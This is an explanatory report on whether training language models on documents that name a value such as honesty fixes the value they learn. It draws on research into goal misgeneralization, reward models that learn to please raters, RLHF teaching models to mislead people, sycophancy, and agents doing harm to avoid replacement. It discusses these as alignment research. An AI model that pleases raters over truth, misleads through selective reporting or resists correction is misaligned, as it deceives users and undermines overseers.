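# Does Training an AI on Statements That Name a Value Teach It the Intended Value?

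## Why rewarded behaviour leaves the learned value open

AI developers want their systems to hold certain values, such as honesty, and to keep to them in untested situations. They mainly train these systems with reward, scoring what a system does on a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But different values can produce the same behaviour. An assistant that gives correct answers may have learned to tell the truth or to please whoever scores it, and as long as the scorer likes correct answers, nobody can tell which from the answers alone. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data fit several values or goals equally well and so do not determine which one the system learns.

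One proposed solution is to train the system on text that names and explains the intended value. Whether the name can teach the system that value depends on what the word comes to represent inside the system, which depends on how such systems learn.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

This report concerns large language models, which are neural networks made of layers of simple calculating units. What a network does depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections between the units. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this training.

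In pretraining, the first stage, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a family quarrel in the right style. It has also learned many facts and how people use words like "honest" and "fair".

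Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers may use demonstration training, which trains the model on examples of the wanted behaviour, usually chat transcripts. Or they may use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model write its own answers and reward the good ones. The reward often depends on which answers people say they prefer, though for mathematics and code a program can sometimes check the result. Either way, the reward is behavioural, meaning that it depends only on what the model does or says.

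As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which carry information about the text, such as its language or tone. An internal variable is a quantity that the activations represent and that can influence the model's choices. Whether a statement is true is a well-studied candidate. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Within any one kind of truth, such as facts about the world or logical inferences, the classifier could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But a model doesn't always use the information that a researcher can read from its activations. When the same group pushed the activations along a direction common to all the kinds of truth, the model's answers got slightly worse, although directions specific to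 one kind of truth improved them.

A network can also represent the correct answer and output a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Classifiers on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, whatever the model wrote. So both the correct answer and the erroneous one can be available inside one network, and training has to settle which one the network gives.

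### Two values behind one honest answer

Suppose that developers reward a model for honest-looking answers. Raters read each answer and give it 1 point if they think it true and 0 if they do not. At least two policies would do well. The model could say what is true, or it could say what its raters believe. On most questions the two coincide:

| Question to the model | What is true | What the rater believes | What the two policies answer |
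|---|---|---|---|
| Is 17 × 3 equal to 51? | Yes | Yes | Both say yes |
| A user claims that water boils at 100°C at sea level. Is the user right? | Yes | Yes | Both say yes |
| Does this short program work? (It has a glaring error in its first line.) | No | No | Both say no |
| Does this long program work? (It has a fault too subtle for the rater to find.) | No | Yes | The first says no, the second says yes |

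The last row follows an example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the agent may have learned either to predict correct labels or to predict the labels the engineer would give. The two differ only on code with a fault the engineer would miss, and by assumption the training set contained no such code.

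Their paper also distinguishes truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest answers, which report the speaker's own best guess about the facts. A model that is wrong about something can still be honest about it. The table avoids this difference by assuming that the model can work out the right answer in every row. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable agent in that position.

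*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment in which the outcome in the last row occurred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raised the raters' approval without necessarily raising correctness, and the raters accepted wrong answers more often after training than before. The experiment used 2024 models, but the mechanism does not depend on the models being weak, since a better writer would, if anything, be more convincing when wrong.

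### Why more reward does not separate them

More training does not settle which value the model learns. Suppose there are 1,000 training questions and the raters are wrong about *k* of them. A model that always gives the answer the raters believe scores 1,000, while a model that always gives the true answer scores 1,000 − *k*. If the raters are never wrong, the two scores tie, however many questions are added. If the raters are wrong about 20 questions, the truthful model scores 980, and reward favours the wrong policy.

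Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of both halves. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, then every agent that scores as well as possible simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the simulator instead of the honest agent.

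To separate the two policies, the training set needs a case where they give different answers, and whoever gives the reward has to be able to tell those answers apart. A developer could plant 20 subtle faults in working programs and score the models' answers about them using a private record of where the faults are. The truthful model would then get full marks, and the model that follows ordinary raters would lose 20 points. Flattery is a simpler case. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes genuine agreement, where a model repeats a user's claim and the claim is right, from sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Rewards on questions where the user is right do nothing to discourage sycophancy. Adding questions where the user is wrong and the grader has the correct answer lets the rewards distinguish the two kinds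 of agreement.

The planted faults help only partly, because they rule out that the AI learned to say what ordinary raters believe, but not that it learned to say what the best-informed grader believes. Ruling that out would take questions that the best-informed grader gets wrong and a still better grader gets right. Eventually no better grader is available, and the remaining questions are the ones people would most like an honest machine to answer. Automatic checks have the same problem, since a program can pass all its tests and still be faulty.

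The impossibility theorem covers training methods that do not favour any one of several equally good agents. In real training, the network's starting weights and the way it learns make some policies easier to reach than others. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised model, a weighted mixture of fixed behaviours in which training changes only the weights in the mixture. Behaviours that score below the best fade away. Reward does not separate behaviours that tie for the best score, but it widens the lead of whichever started with the larger share. Real networks also change the behaviours themselves, so the result is suggestive at most, but it explains why people have looked for ways to give the intended value a head start before the rewards begin. Text that names the value is one candidate.

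### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin, which in training always lay at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level.

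CoinRun is a useful example because a small change to training greatly reduced the problem. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. Those levels correspond to the last row in the honesty table. The large difference is that a game designer can put a coin anywhere, and the program can always detect whether the agent touched it.

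Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widened the definition beyond reinforcement learning. In their account, goal misgeneralization occurs when a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, even though the feedback in training was correct. They distinguish this from a badly chosen reward, since correct feedback can be consistent with more than one goal. They recommend more varied training data but acknowledge that developers have to foresee which variations will matter. In one of their hypothetical cases, which is close to the honesty example, a coding system learns to get people to click the "merge" button that accepts its work, and for a long time the best way to get clicks is to write good code.

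Shah and colleagues also concede that they built many of their examples to demonstrate the failure, so the examples do not show how common it is. Researchers have since produced the failure in language models. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded a small model on questions with one label, and its accuracy on identical questions with another label fell to zero. Friedl and colleagues have since supplied the impossibility proof.

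### Training on statements

Declarative training means training a model on text that states or discusses a value, rather than on examples of acting on it. A new pharmacy assistant could learn the shop's ways by watching a colleague serve customers. Or, before serving anyone, she could read a page saying that staff always mention a cheaper medicine that works as well, because customers have to be able to trust the advice. For a language model, the equivalent of that page is a set of documents. The model trains on them as it did in pretraining, by predicting the next word, without raters or scores.

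Training a model on statements that name a value helps only if the model can use those statements later. Out-of-context reasoning is the ability to use information that appeared only in training documents, without a reminder in the prompt. People do this constantly. For example, someone who read last week that a bridge closes on Sundays will take another road on Sunday without needing a sign.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed that language models can, within limits, act on descriptions they saw only in training. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and another said that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's replies. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's assistant would answer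 a question about the weather. The correct response was to reply in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. Models trained on one wording of each description failed completely. With about 300 paraphrases of each, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot, and part of the time when it named only the company. Larger models did better, but the largest, GPT-3, is now several generations old.

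The term "out-of-context reasoning" is used in different ways. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, applies it to any conclusion that requires real reasoning when the steps do not appear in the model's context. His example is a model immediately naming the winner of the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps. The narrower sense, in which information from training documents affects the model's behaviour, is the one relevant to values.

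### Three questions in place of one

A model trained on statements that name a value could fail to learn it at any of three points, and people often present evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

After reading thousands of documents about honesty, a model links the word "honesty" to some internal variable, which may not represent the intended concept. The variable might represent whether a statement matches what the model takes to be true. It might instead represent whether people would praise the statement as honest, how closely it resembles familiar examples of honesty, or whether it contains phrases that often occur near the word.

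A model that has learned the concept of a value may not act on it. For example, it can write a good essay on honesty and still flatter its users. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show this gap in *Behavioral Couplings*, though with quirks instead of values. They trained models on documents about invented characters with two traits each. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After training on the documents alone, the models showed almost nothing of either trait. The researchers then fine-tuned them on question-and-answer pairs that displayed only one trait, and the other trait also appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. The same fine-tuning without the documents did not produce the second trait. Documents can therefore change how a model responds to later training, even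 if a test straight after the documents shows almost no effect on its behaviour.

A concept learned in training may not guide action in situations unlike those in training, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The CoinRun agent appeared to perform perfectly until the coin was moved. Similarly, a model might connect "honesty" with truth and act on it in ordinary conversation, but drop it during a long task that nobody is monitoring. Good behaviour on familiar questions cannot rule this out, because the intended value and its rivals lead to the same actions there, as in the first three rows of the table. A useful test has to put the model in a situation it did not train on, where the intended value and its rivals would lead to different actions.

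## The argument that naming a value settles which value is learned

The case for declarative training starts from the fact that a developer can describe an act that she could not recognise, and so could not score, when it happens. If she cannot find the subtle fault in a long program, she cannot reward an assistant for pointing it out. She can still write "An honest assistant reports the faults that its user would have missed," because she only needs words that the reader understands.

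Pretraining gives a fairly good reason to think that a language model understands the words that name values. Much of the text that a base model learns to predict is about people who lie, suspect others of lying, confess or keep quiet. Keeping track of what the witness knows and what the jury believes helps a person guess the next line of a cross-examination, and it should help a network too. By the time fine-tuning begins, the model very probably has some internal variable close to the human concept of honesty, and a word that goes with it. Developers then only have to indicate which concept they mean, rather than build it out of rewards.

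A sentence that names a value can settle which value is learned where examples cannot, because any list of rewarded acts is finite and the word "honest" applies to cases beyond the list. English speakers needed no examples about software to see that hiding a known fault from a customer is dishonest. A document that contains the word therefore covers the undetectable fault, along with many cases its writer never thought of. Pretraining text is finite too, so the model may have learned a slightly different concept from the one its developers have in mind. Advocates of declarative training expect millions of uses in varied situations to specify the word's meaning far more precisely than a few thousand scored answers specify a policy.

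### Three explanations of a taste in cheese

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, can illustrate how a document could change what a model learns from examples. The numbers below are invented, and training a network need not follow the rule.

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on chats in which it prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Three explanations fit the chats equally well. The model may have learned a habit about cheese that extends to nothing else, a preference for whatever is affordable, or a preference for whatever is American. Say that before any chats, the probability that training produces the habit is 0.60, with 0.25 for the preference for affordability and 0.15 for the preference for American origin.

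Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by how likely the evidence is under that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The chats are equally likely under all three explanations, so the rule multiplies all three probabilities by the same number, and rescaling returns them to their original values. The probability of the affordability explanation stays at 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 after ten thousand more chats of the same kind.

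The training data might also include a document that says, "The assistant recommends cream cheese because nearly everyone can afford it, and it would choose a coat or a train ticket on the same grounds." If this text is 20 times as probable under the affordability explanation as under either rival, the weight on affordability rises to 0.25 × 20 = 5, while the weights on the rivals stay at 0.60 and 0.15. The probability that affordability is the right explanation is then 5 ÷ 5.75, or about 0.87.

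| Explanation | Before the chats | After the chats | Weight from the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit about cheese | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Affordability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.87 |
| American origin | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.03 |

The result depends on the factor of 20. With a factor of 3, the probability of affordability would be exactly one half, and reaching 0.99 would take a factor of about 300. A document that only praised cream cheese would have a factor of 1 and change nothing, because all three explanations predict such praise equally well. Most of the factor comes from the clause about coats and train tickets, since a habit confined to cheese gives no reason to expect it. The document gives equal support to any rival explanation that predicts it as well as affordability does, such as a taste for whatever people would praise as affordable.

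Repetition doesn't help much on this view either, because a paraphrase of a document one already has is hardly new evidence. Two unrelated documents with a factor of 20 each would give a combined factor of 400 and raise the probability of affordability above 0.99. The Pangolin experiment used paraphrases for a different purpose, to make the description usable at all.

A well-chosen example could do the same job as the document. One chat in which the model picks a cheap imported coat over an expensive American one would count heavily against both rivals. Documents are therefore a convenience in the cheese case, but they matter more for honesty, because no developer can supply an example that separates honesty from its rivals.

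### Attaching value directly to a concept

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, proposed in 2023 to do without the examples as well. If a system already has a concept of something good, he reasoned, its developers could attach value to that concept directly. The system he had in mind does not exist yet, and it differs from a language model. One part would produce thoughts, including plans, and another would give each thought a positive or negative value. The system would pursue the plans with high values.

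Byrnes illustrates the idea with a person who becomes devoted to the moon because someone they idolise has raved about it. Although it makes little sense to call the moon good or bad, the person starts to gaze at it, wants to go there and would fight a villain who planned to blow it up. In his account, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so raising the value of "the moon" makes every plan that involves the moon more attractive.

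He suggested the concept "human flourishing" for the machine. A system that had been exposed to a lot of human language would already have the concept, because it would need it to understand people who use the phrase. Its developers would find the neural activity that corresponds to the concept and assign that activity a very high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, adds that the developers would then switch off the process that revises the system's desires in response to reward, or at least restrict it so that the inserted desire never fades and no other desire rivals it.

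To pick out the concept, Byrnes would show the system videos and record which neurons respond when somebody says "human flourishing". He admits that those neurons might instead represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. He would therefore check when the neurons are active and what they connect to before giving the candidate concept any value. A language model trained on documents has the same problem, because in both cases the word is used to find the concept, and a word occurs alongside many things besides its meaning.

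He also explains why he did not choose "I am being corrigible and helpful" as the target, where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction and shutdown. To find the neural activity for that thought, developers would have to catch the system while it was sincerely helpful, and they cannot tell from its conduct whether it is sincere or pretending. The assistant's own honesty poses the same difficulty. Developers who used videos of truthful people might find a concept of other people's honesty, which may not be the variable that is active when the system itself tells the truth. Documents have some advantage here because their writers can make statements about the assistant itself. Only experiments can settle whether the model then connects "the assistant" with its own conduct.

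Byrnes saw no strong reason to believe that the plan would work or that it would fail. He described the concept of human flourishing as a loose bundle of associations, which might stop fitting together as the system learned more or as the world changed. The developers would have no control over what the system then came to value. A competent system would also have to value useful steps, such as charging its battery, and these might come to compete with the original aim. The developers would have to edit the system after it had learned the concept but before it could resist them.

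By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic, and he described a trade-off, with the plan at one extreme, that he offered no way to resolve. If reward keeps revising a system's desires, they come to fit the reward so closely that the system learns to exploit every mistake in how its developers defined it. If the developers stop the revision to protect a desire they like, the system has to extend that desire to new situations on its own.

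### Human concepts that arrive before the rewards

In Byrnes's plan, developers make the system care by hand, a step that training on documents does not include. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) gives a reason to hope that caring may follow more easily than feared. Carlsmith wrote it shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward.

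Carlsmith points out that pretraining on human writing teaches models the concepts of "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early. He grants that a model can understand these concepts without being moved by them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to natural selection, and Carlsmith thinks the comparison fails here. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it could not have made people want to pass on their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genes. Developers could train a language model to want to be honest, because it already has the concept of honesty.

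Training changes the weights in small steps, and giving an existing variable more influence takes a smaller change than building a new one, which may help to explain why concepts learned early would have an advantage. The same reasoning also favours some unwelcome concepts. A model that has read many novels, sales letters and school reports also has concepts of what a listener wants to hear and of what a teacher will mark as correct. So Carlsmith's point makes a model likelier to learn human concepts than strange ones, but it does little to decide between two human concepts that recommend the same behaviour. In the cheese example, affordability and American origin are both ordinary ideas, and the document was needed to separate them.

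Researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people can recognise. Carlsmith counts this in his favour but concedes that serious selection effects are at work, presumably because people are more likely to notice and publish recognisable representations. He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would turn out to be strange if anyone fully understood them, and he finds the prospect of relying on such systems alarming. His standard for "human-like" is also rather weak, since a machine devoted to making paperclips would meet it as long as the machine had the ordinary idea of a paperclip.

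Carlsmith also argues that an AI may be safe even if it learns a slightly different value from the intended one. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The AI may still be safe if the two concepts agree in the new situations that matter, just as two honest people can both be trustworthy while disagreeing about a far-fetched hypothetical. Carlsmith thinks such differences matter least when a value is used to rule out actions. He compares recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which a slightly odd concept of a cat will usually allow, with producing the most cat-like image possible, which exaggerates anything odd in the concept. Byrnes's target is demanding in the same way as the second task, since his machine would search for the plans that best matched its idea of human flourishing.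 Carlsmith presents the contrast as an intuition that argument could overturn, and he admits that a less human concept makes behaviour in new cases harder to predict.

### Why a fact about a value should become a motive

The most serious objection to this argument is that a model could have exactly the right concept and still not act on it. People who work on AI safety call this "the genie knows but doesn't care". In the cheese example, 0.87 is the probability of an explanation, and knowing the explanation of someone's choices does not usually make a person choose the same way.

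Byrnes describes two separate learning processes, one that revises what a system believes and another that revises what it wants. Someone who hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala has a new belief and the same desires as before. The belief can still change what they do, since a person who already wants to visit the capital will now book a flight to the right city. If a language model works like this, then learning that "honest assistants admit their mistakes" would change its beliefs without changing what it wants. A model that wanted approval could use that belief to imitate an honest assistant whenever someone was watching, and a document that explained more fully how honest assistants behave would help it do so better.

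Philosophers have long disputed whether someone can understand a value without caring about it. In *Alienation and meta-ethics*, another of his essays, Carlsmith imagines people who understand everything, including that helium is what ultimately matters, and who still do not care about helium. He allows that the story may be confused, because it assumes that someone can fully understand why they should do a thing and have no motivation to do it. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. Even if they are right, that would not help a developer much, because she could not be sure that a model which talks well about honesty understands it.

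The example of the pharmacy assistant who read the shop's page about cheaper medicines makes the gap easy to overlook. She acts on the page because she already wants to keep her job and treat customers decently, and she learns from it what that involves in this shop. It is much less clear what motives a language model already has when it is trained on its documents.

One answer is that a base model does not need a separate desire, because all it does is continue text. If the model has learned that an assistant is honest, then honest words are the most likely continuation of text about that assistant, and the model writes them. Unlike the statement about Kampala, a statement about the assistant would then directly affect what the model writes next. The models that answered as Pangolin in German had read only a description of Pangolin. Researchers disagree about whether beliefs and desires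 are separate things in a machine. Byrnes expects two connected structures, whereas John Wentworth, who has made a similar proposal, expects a single large one that contains both. Wentworth's picture seems closer to the truth for language models, and it makes the gap narrower.

But this answer covers only documents about the assistant, not essays on honesty in general, and it weakens as training moves away from prediction. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, whether or not the character in the documents would have written it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results consistent with this concern. Midtraining means training on documents after pretraining and before the later stages. Documents about misaligned AI made the model's behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further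 training in reasoning. Models trained on documents about well-behaved AI did not score substantially differently from models trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI describes the results as early and hopes that other varieties of the method will do better. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a description, once learned, will keep governing what the model does.

Li and colleagues give the documents a smaller role. In their account, the model learns from the documents which values are intended and why, and demonstrations then give it the motivation to act on them. This fits their finding that neither kind of training alone worked nearly as well as the two combined in tests of whether an AI agent would do harm to avoid being replaced.

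A plausible mechanism is that the documents determine which part of the network the demonstrations strengthen, rather than motivating the model. When the training algorithm processes a chat in which the assistant chooses cream cheese, it makes that choice more likely by adjusting connections between units. How much a connection changes depends on how much signal it carries during the chat, and a connection that carries none does not change. Without the documents, the model's variable for affordability may be inactive when the subject is cheese, so the chat strengthens something narrower. After training on documents that link the assistant's tastes to affordability, the variable may be active when the assistant talks about cheese, and the same chat then strengthens its influence on what the assistant chooses. The preference can spread to coats and train tickets because they involve the same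 variable.

This is a good reply to the objection, but it is a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and it leaves two difficulties. Demonstrations strengthen every active variable that helps produce the right words, so if a variable for pleasing the user is active too, it grows along with the intended one. The documents may also have done nothing to make that variable less active.

The other difficulty is how strongly the AI holds the value. Carlsmith points out that an AI may be somewhat motivated not to lie and still decide to lie when the stakes are high. Most demonstrations come from ordinary conversations in which the assistant loses nothing by telling the truth, so they cannot show how much it would give up to stay honest. He thinks an unlimited aversion to lying would make a system too cautious to be useful, so he expects any such constraint to have a finite weight, which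 developers would have to get right. Even with the right weight, a system that refuses to lie but badly wants some outcome may look for a way to deceive people that falls just outside its concept of lying.

### What the argument depends on

The argument holds only if the model has the concept, the model associates the word with that concept, and its actions come to depend on the concept. A remedy for the failure of one condition may be useless or harmful when a different condition has failed.

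The assumption about the concept is the safest of these for familiar values in familiar settings, but it is less safe for the future. Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs reasoning with concepts such as "honest" will face decisions very unlike those people are used to. Suppose a thousand copies of a model work on one project, and one copy withholds from a user something that another copy knows. Ordinary usage may not settle whether that is a lie. More text about honesty in the ordinary sense would not help, and somebody would have to work out what honesty requires in such a case and write it down.

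If the model has the concept but has linked the word to something else, more documents of the same kind make the problem worse, because each one strengthens the wrong link. The remedy is to write about cases where the intended value and its likely substitutes lead to different behavior. This is why the clause about coats had such a large effect in the cheese example. For honesty, the documents would show an assistant telling a user something unwelcome and getting no thanks for it.

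Finally, the model may connect the word to the right concept while its actions depend on something else. To find out, a researcher has to change the variable for truth in the model's activations and see whether its choices change too, or put the model in a situation where it would lose something by being honest. Asking the model about honesty or detecting the variable isn't enough, since the model may not use that variable when it acts. If its choices don't follow the value when honesty has a downside, more documents are unlikely to help without demonstrations, including some in which the assistant tells the truth and loses something by it.

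## What else a value word could select

If a developer trains a network on writing about honesty instead of scoring its honest acts, the ambiguity is in the word rather than the act. Training could link the word "honest" to the network's variable for truth-telling or to some other variable that accompanies the word in most text. The link between a word and the internal variable it comes to select is the word's binding. The developer cannot check a binding by rereading her documents, because she reads them with her own understanding of the words.

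The cheese calculation did not show this problem because it treated "affordable" as a single explanation. The document about cream cheese raised the probability of a taste for affordable things from 0.25 to 0.87. But affordable things have a low price, they tend to look cheap, and thrifty people tend to praise them. If the document only uses the word "affordable", all three readings predict it equally well, and they split the 0.87 in proportion to their original probabilities. Suppose the original 0.25 consisted of 0.10 for low price, 0.05 for cheap appearance and 0.10 for whatever thrifty people praise (these numbers are invented too). The probability of low price then rises only to 0.35.

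More documents of the same kind do not help much, because they support all three readings equally and leave the probability of low price at two fifths. A different story could change that, such as one in which the assistant recommends a smart-looking coat for £30 over a shabby one for £80, and the buyer's thrifty aunt, who hasn't seen the price, calls the smart one an extravagance. If this story is 20 times as probable under low price as under any other reading, the probability of low price rises to 0.93.

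| Explanation | Before any document | After a document that only uses the word | After the coat story as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Cheap appearance | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| What thrifty people praise | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Habit about cheese | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| American origin | 0.15 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 |

The word "honesty" has the same problem, because the model could connect it to praise, resemblance to familiar examples or stock phrases instead. The model may also connect the word to honesty but take the statement to be about somebody else.

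### Praise for honesty

People apply the word "honest" on the evidence they have. An employer who calls a former clerk honest in a reference has noticed no lies, but the clerk may have lied undetected. Much of the non-fiction in a model's training text therefore links the word to a reputation for honesty about as closely as to honesty itself. Documents written by developers could strengthen the link to reputation, since an article in favour of honest assistants is likely to describe some grateful users.

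A lie can earn more praise for honesty than the truth when the lie sounds more honest. Suppose a user wrongly believes that the assistant keeps secret copies of his files, and he asks it to come clean. If the assistant denies it, he will think it is still being evasive, but if it invents a confession, he will thank it for finally being honest. An assistant for which "honest" selects truth-telling will deny keeping copies anyway, while one for which the word selects praise will probably confess.

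Some people hope that training will favour the intended value because it is simpler. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* attributes a version of this hope to John Wentworth. In Wentworth's picture, a concept of what people value is fairly simple, while a concept of how the training data came about is more complicated but fits the data better. Some pressure towards simplicity, such as added noise, might then keep the system on the simple concept. Byrnes doubts that the good concept is the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading" and notes that both require a model of the other person's beliefs. He also expects the system to learn "don't get caught" first, because people get annoyed as soon as they notice they have been misled. If so, stopping training early would leave the system with the bad rule.

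Byrnes is describing a system that learns from reward, and a system that learns from text has an advantage over it. A rater can't penalise a lie she doesn't notice, but novels, histories and court reports are full of lies that fooled everyone present. A reader learns both that the guests all believed the doctor and what the doctor had done. To predict such text well, a network has to distinguish what happened from what people thought had happened, and English has different words for the two, as in "he was honest" and "he seemed honest". This probably makes the approval reading much less likely after training on documents than after training on ratings. It is still possible, because a network that represents both things might connect "honest" with what people believe when the sentence is about an assistant with happy users. To guard against this, a developer could include the false-confession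 case in her documents, with the user still angry at the end.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a capable AI would mislead people because doing so serves some other plan, and hardly ever because it values not getting caught. Byrnes answered that both can happen, just as a runner avoids stubbing her toe because she has a marathon coming up and also because it hurts. If the AI has learned to link the word "honest" to approval, better documents might correct that, but they will not change an AI that understands honesty and wants approval for some other end.

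### Facts that nobody observes

The gap between honesty and praise is an instance of what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that learns what someone values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks those worlds as high as the peaceful ones. Occasionally a picture includes a news broadcast about mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

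The wrong conclusion can also fit the data better. Suppose the AI shows people pictures of 100 worlds, 10 of which contain a genocide, and the pictures reveal it in only 2. The rule "people dislike worlds with a genocide" wrongly predicts a low rank for the other 8, while the rule "people dislike worlds with mass graves on the news" makes no mistakes.

Wentworth traces the problem to the fact that people mostly value latent variables, which are quantities they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a smiling stranger is happy or grimacing. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago has had a good life, even if she never finds out. If *X* stands for the hidden facts and *D* for the evidence she has seen, she cares about *u*(*X*), the value of the world as it is. But she can only report E[*u*(*X*) | *D*], the average value of the worlds compatible with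 her evidence. An AI that learns from her reports learns about this average, and it can raise the average by changing the evidence.

The obvious fix is to ask people to rank the AI's actions instead of using pictures. Wentworth thinks this would work for ideal reasoners with accurate beliefs and unlimited time. But real people cannot work out all of an action's consequences, and their beliefs about the world may be wrong. They may even lack the concepts to understand the action, as a premodern farmer would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering.

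Wentworth also describes a harder problem, that some of the things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what an AI should do for that person. The AI could adopt the person's picture of the world and share its errors, or it could use a better picture, in which the thing the person cares about may have no counterpart. He accepts that many concepts do have counterparts. "Tree", for example, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and that even an alien would find useful for prediction.

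Training on documents deals with part of this problem. A writer can state the hidden fact outright, for example that a massacre took place and no newspaper reported it, and add that the massacre made the world worse. No ranking of pictures could convey that. Wentworth makes an exception for AI that purely imitates people. He expects such AI to have mostly unrelated problems, chiefly the failings of the people it imitates. A base model is fairly close to pure imitation, but the exception applies less and less as later training rewards the model for results.

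Honesty has its own pointers problem, which documents do not address. An honest speaker reports what she believes, and an assistant's beliefs are hidden inside its network. Nearly everything people have written about honesty concerns human beliefs, and a human writer can guess fairly well what it is for another human to believe something. Nobody can yet say as confidently which variable in a network counts as a belief, so training on the sentence "The assistant says only what it believes" relies on the training process to find one.

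### What honest people are usually like

The word "honest" might select resemblance to honest characters in stories, who return the wallet, own up to the broken window and speak bluntly to powerful people. Liars in stories sweat and contradict themselves. A network could predict a great deal of text by tracking resemblance to these familiar characters. An assistant that learned "honest" this way would be blunter than honesty requires, and it would miss unfamiliar kinds of dishonesty. For example, a charity might ask it to write up the year's results when eleven of the charity's twelve measures have got worse. The assistant could describe only the one that improved, accurately and with its source. Nothing in the report would look like a lie, but donors would believe that the charity had had a good year.

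In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a case where the loose associations that make up a concept conflict. Talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith fits some of the associations of "helpful" and clashes with others. A person facing this choice would keep thinking about it, repeatedly consult their own social feelings, and arrive at some view. Byrnes does not know what an AI would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it does not care about.

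Byrnes thinks people underestimate the danger because of an illusion. A phrase like "human flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When someone asks whether a strange future society is flourishing, she looks at it from several angles and notices whether she likes it. Her answer agrees with her values because her values produced it, so the concept seems to extend to new cases by itself. An AI that only matched the new society against familiar examples would have no such reaction to consult, and Byrnes expected it to make mistakes that people would find blatant. The illusion is probably weaker for "honest", whose meaning is more factual, but it still applies, because the same remark can be "candid" to someone who approves of it and "tactless" to someone who doesn't.

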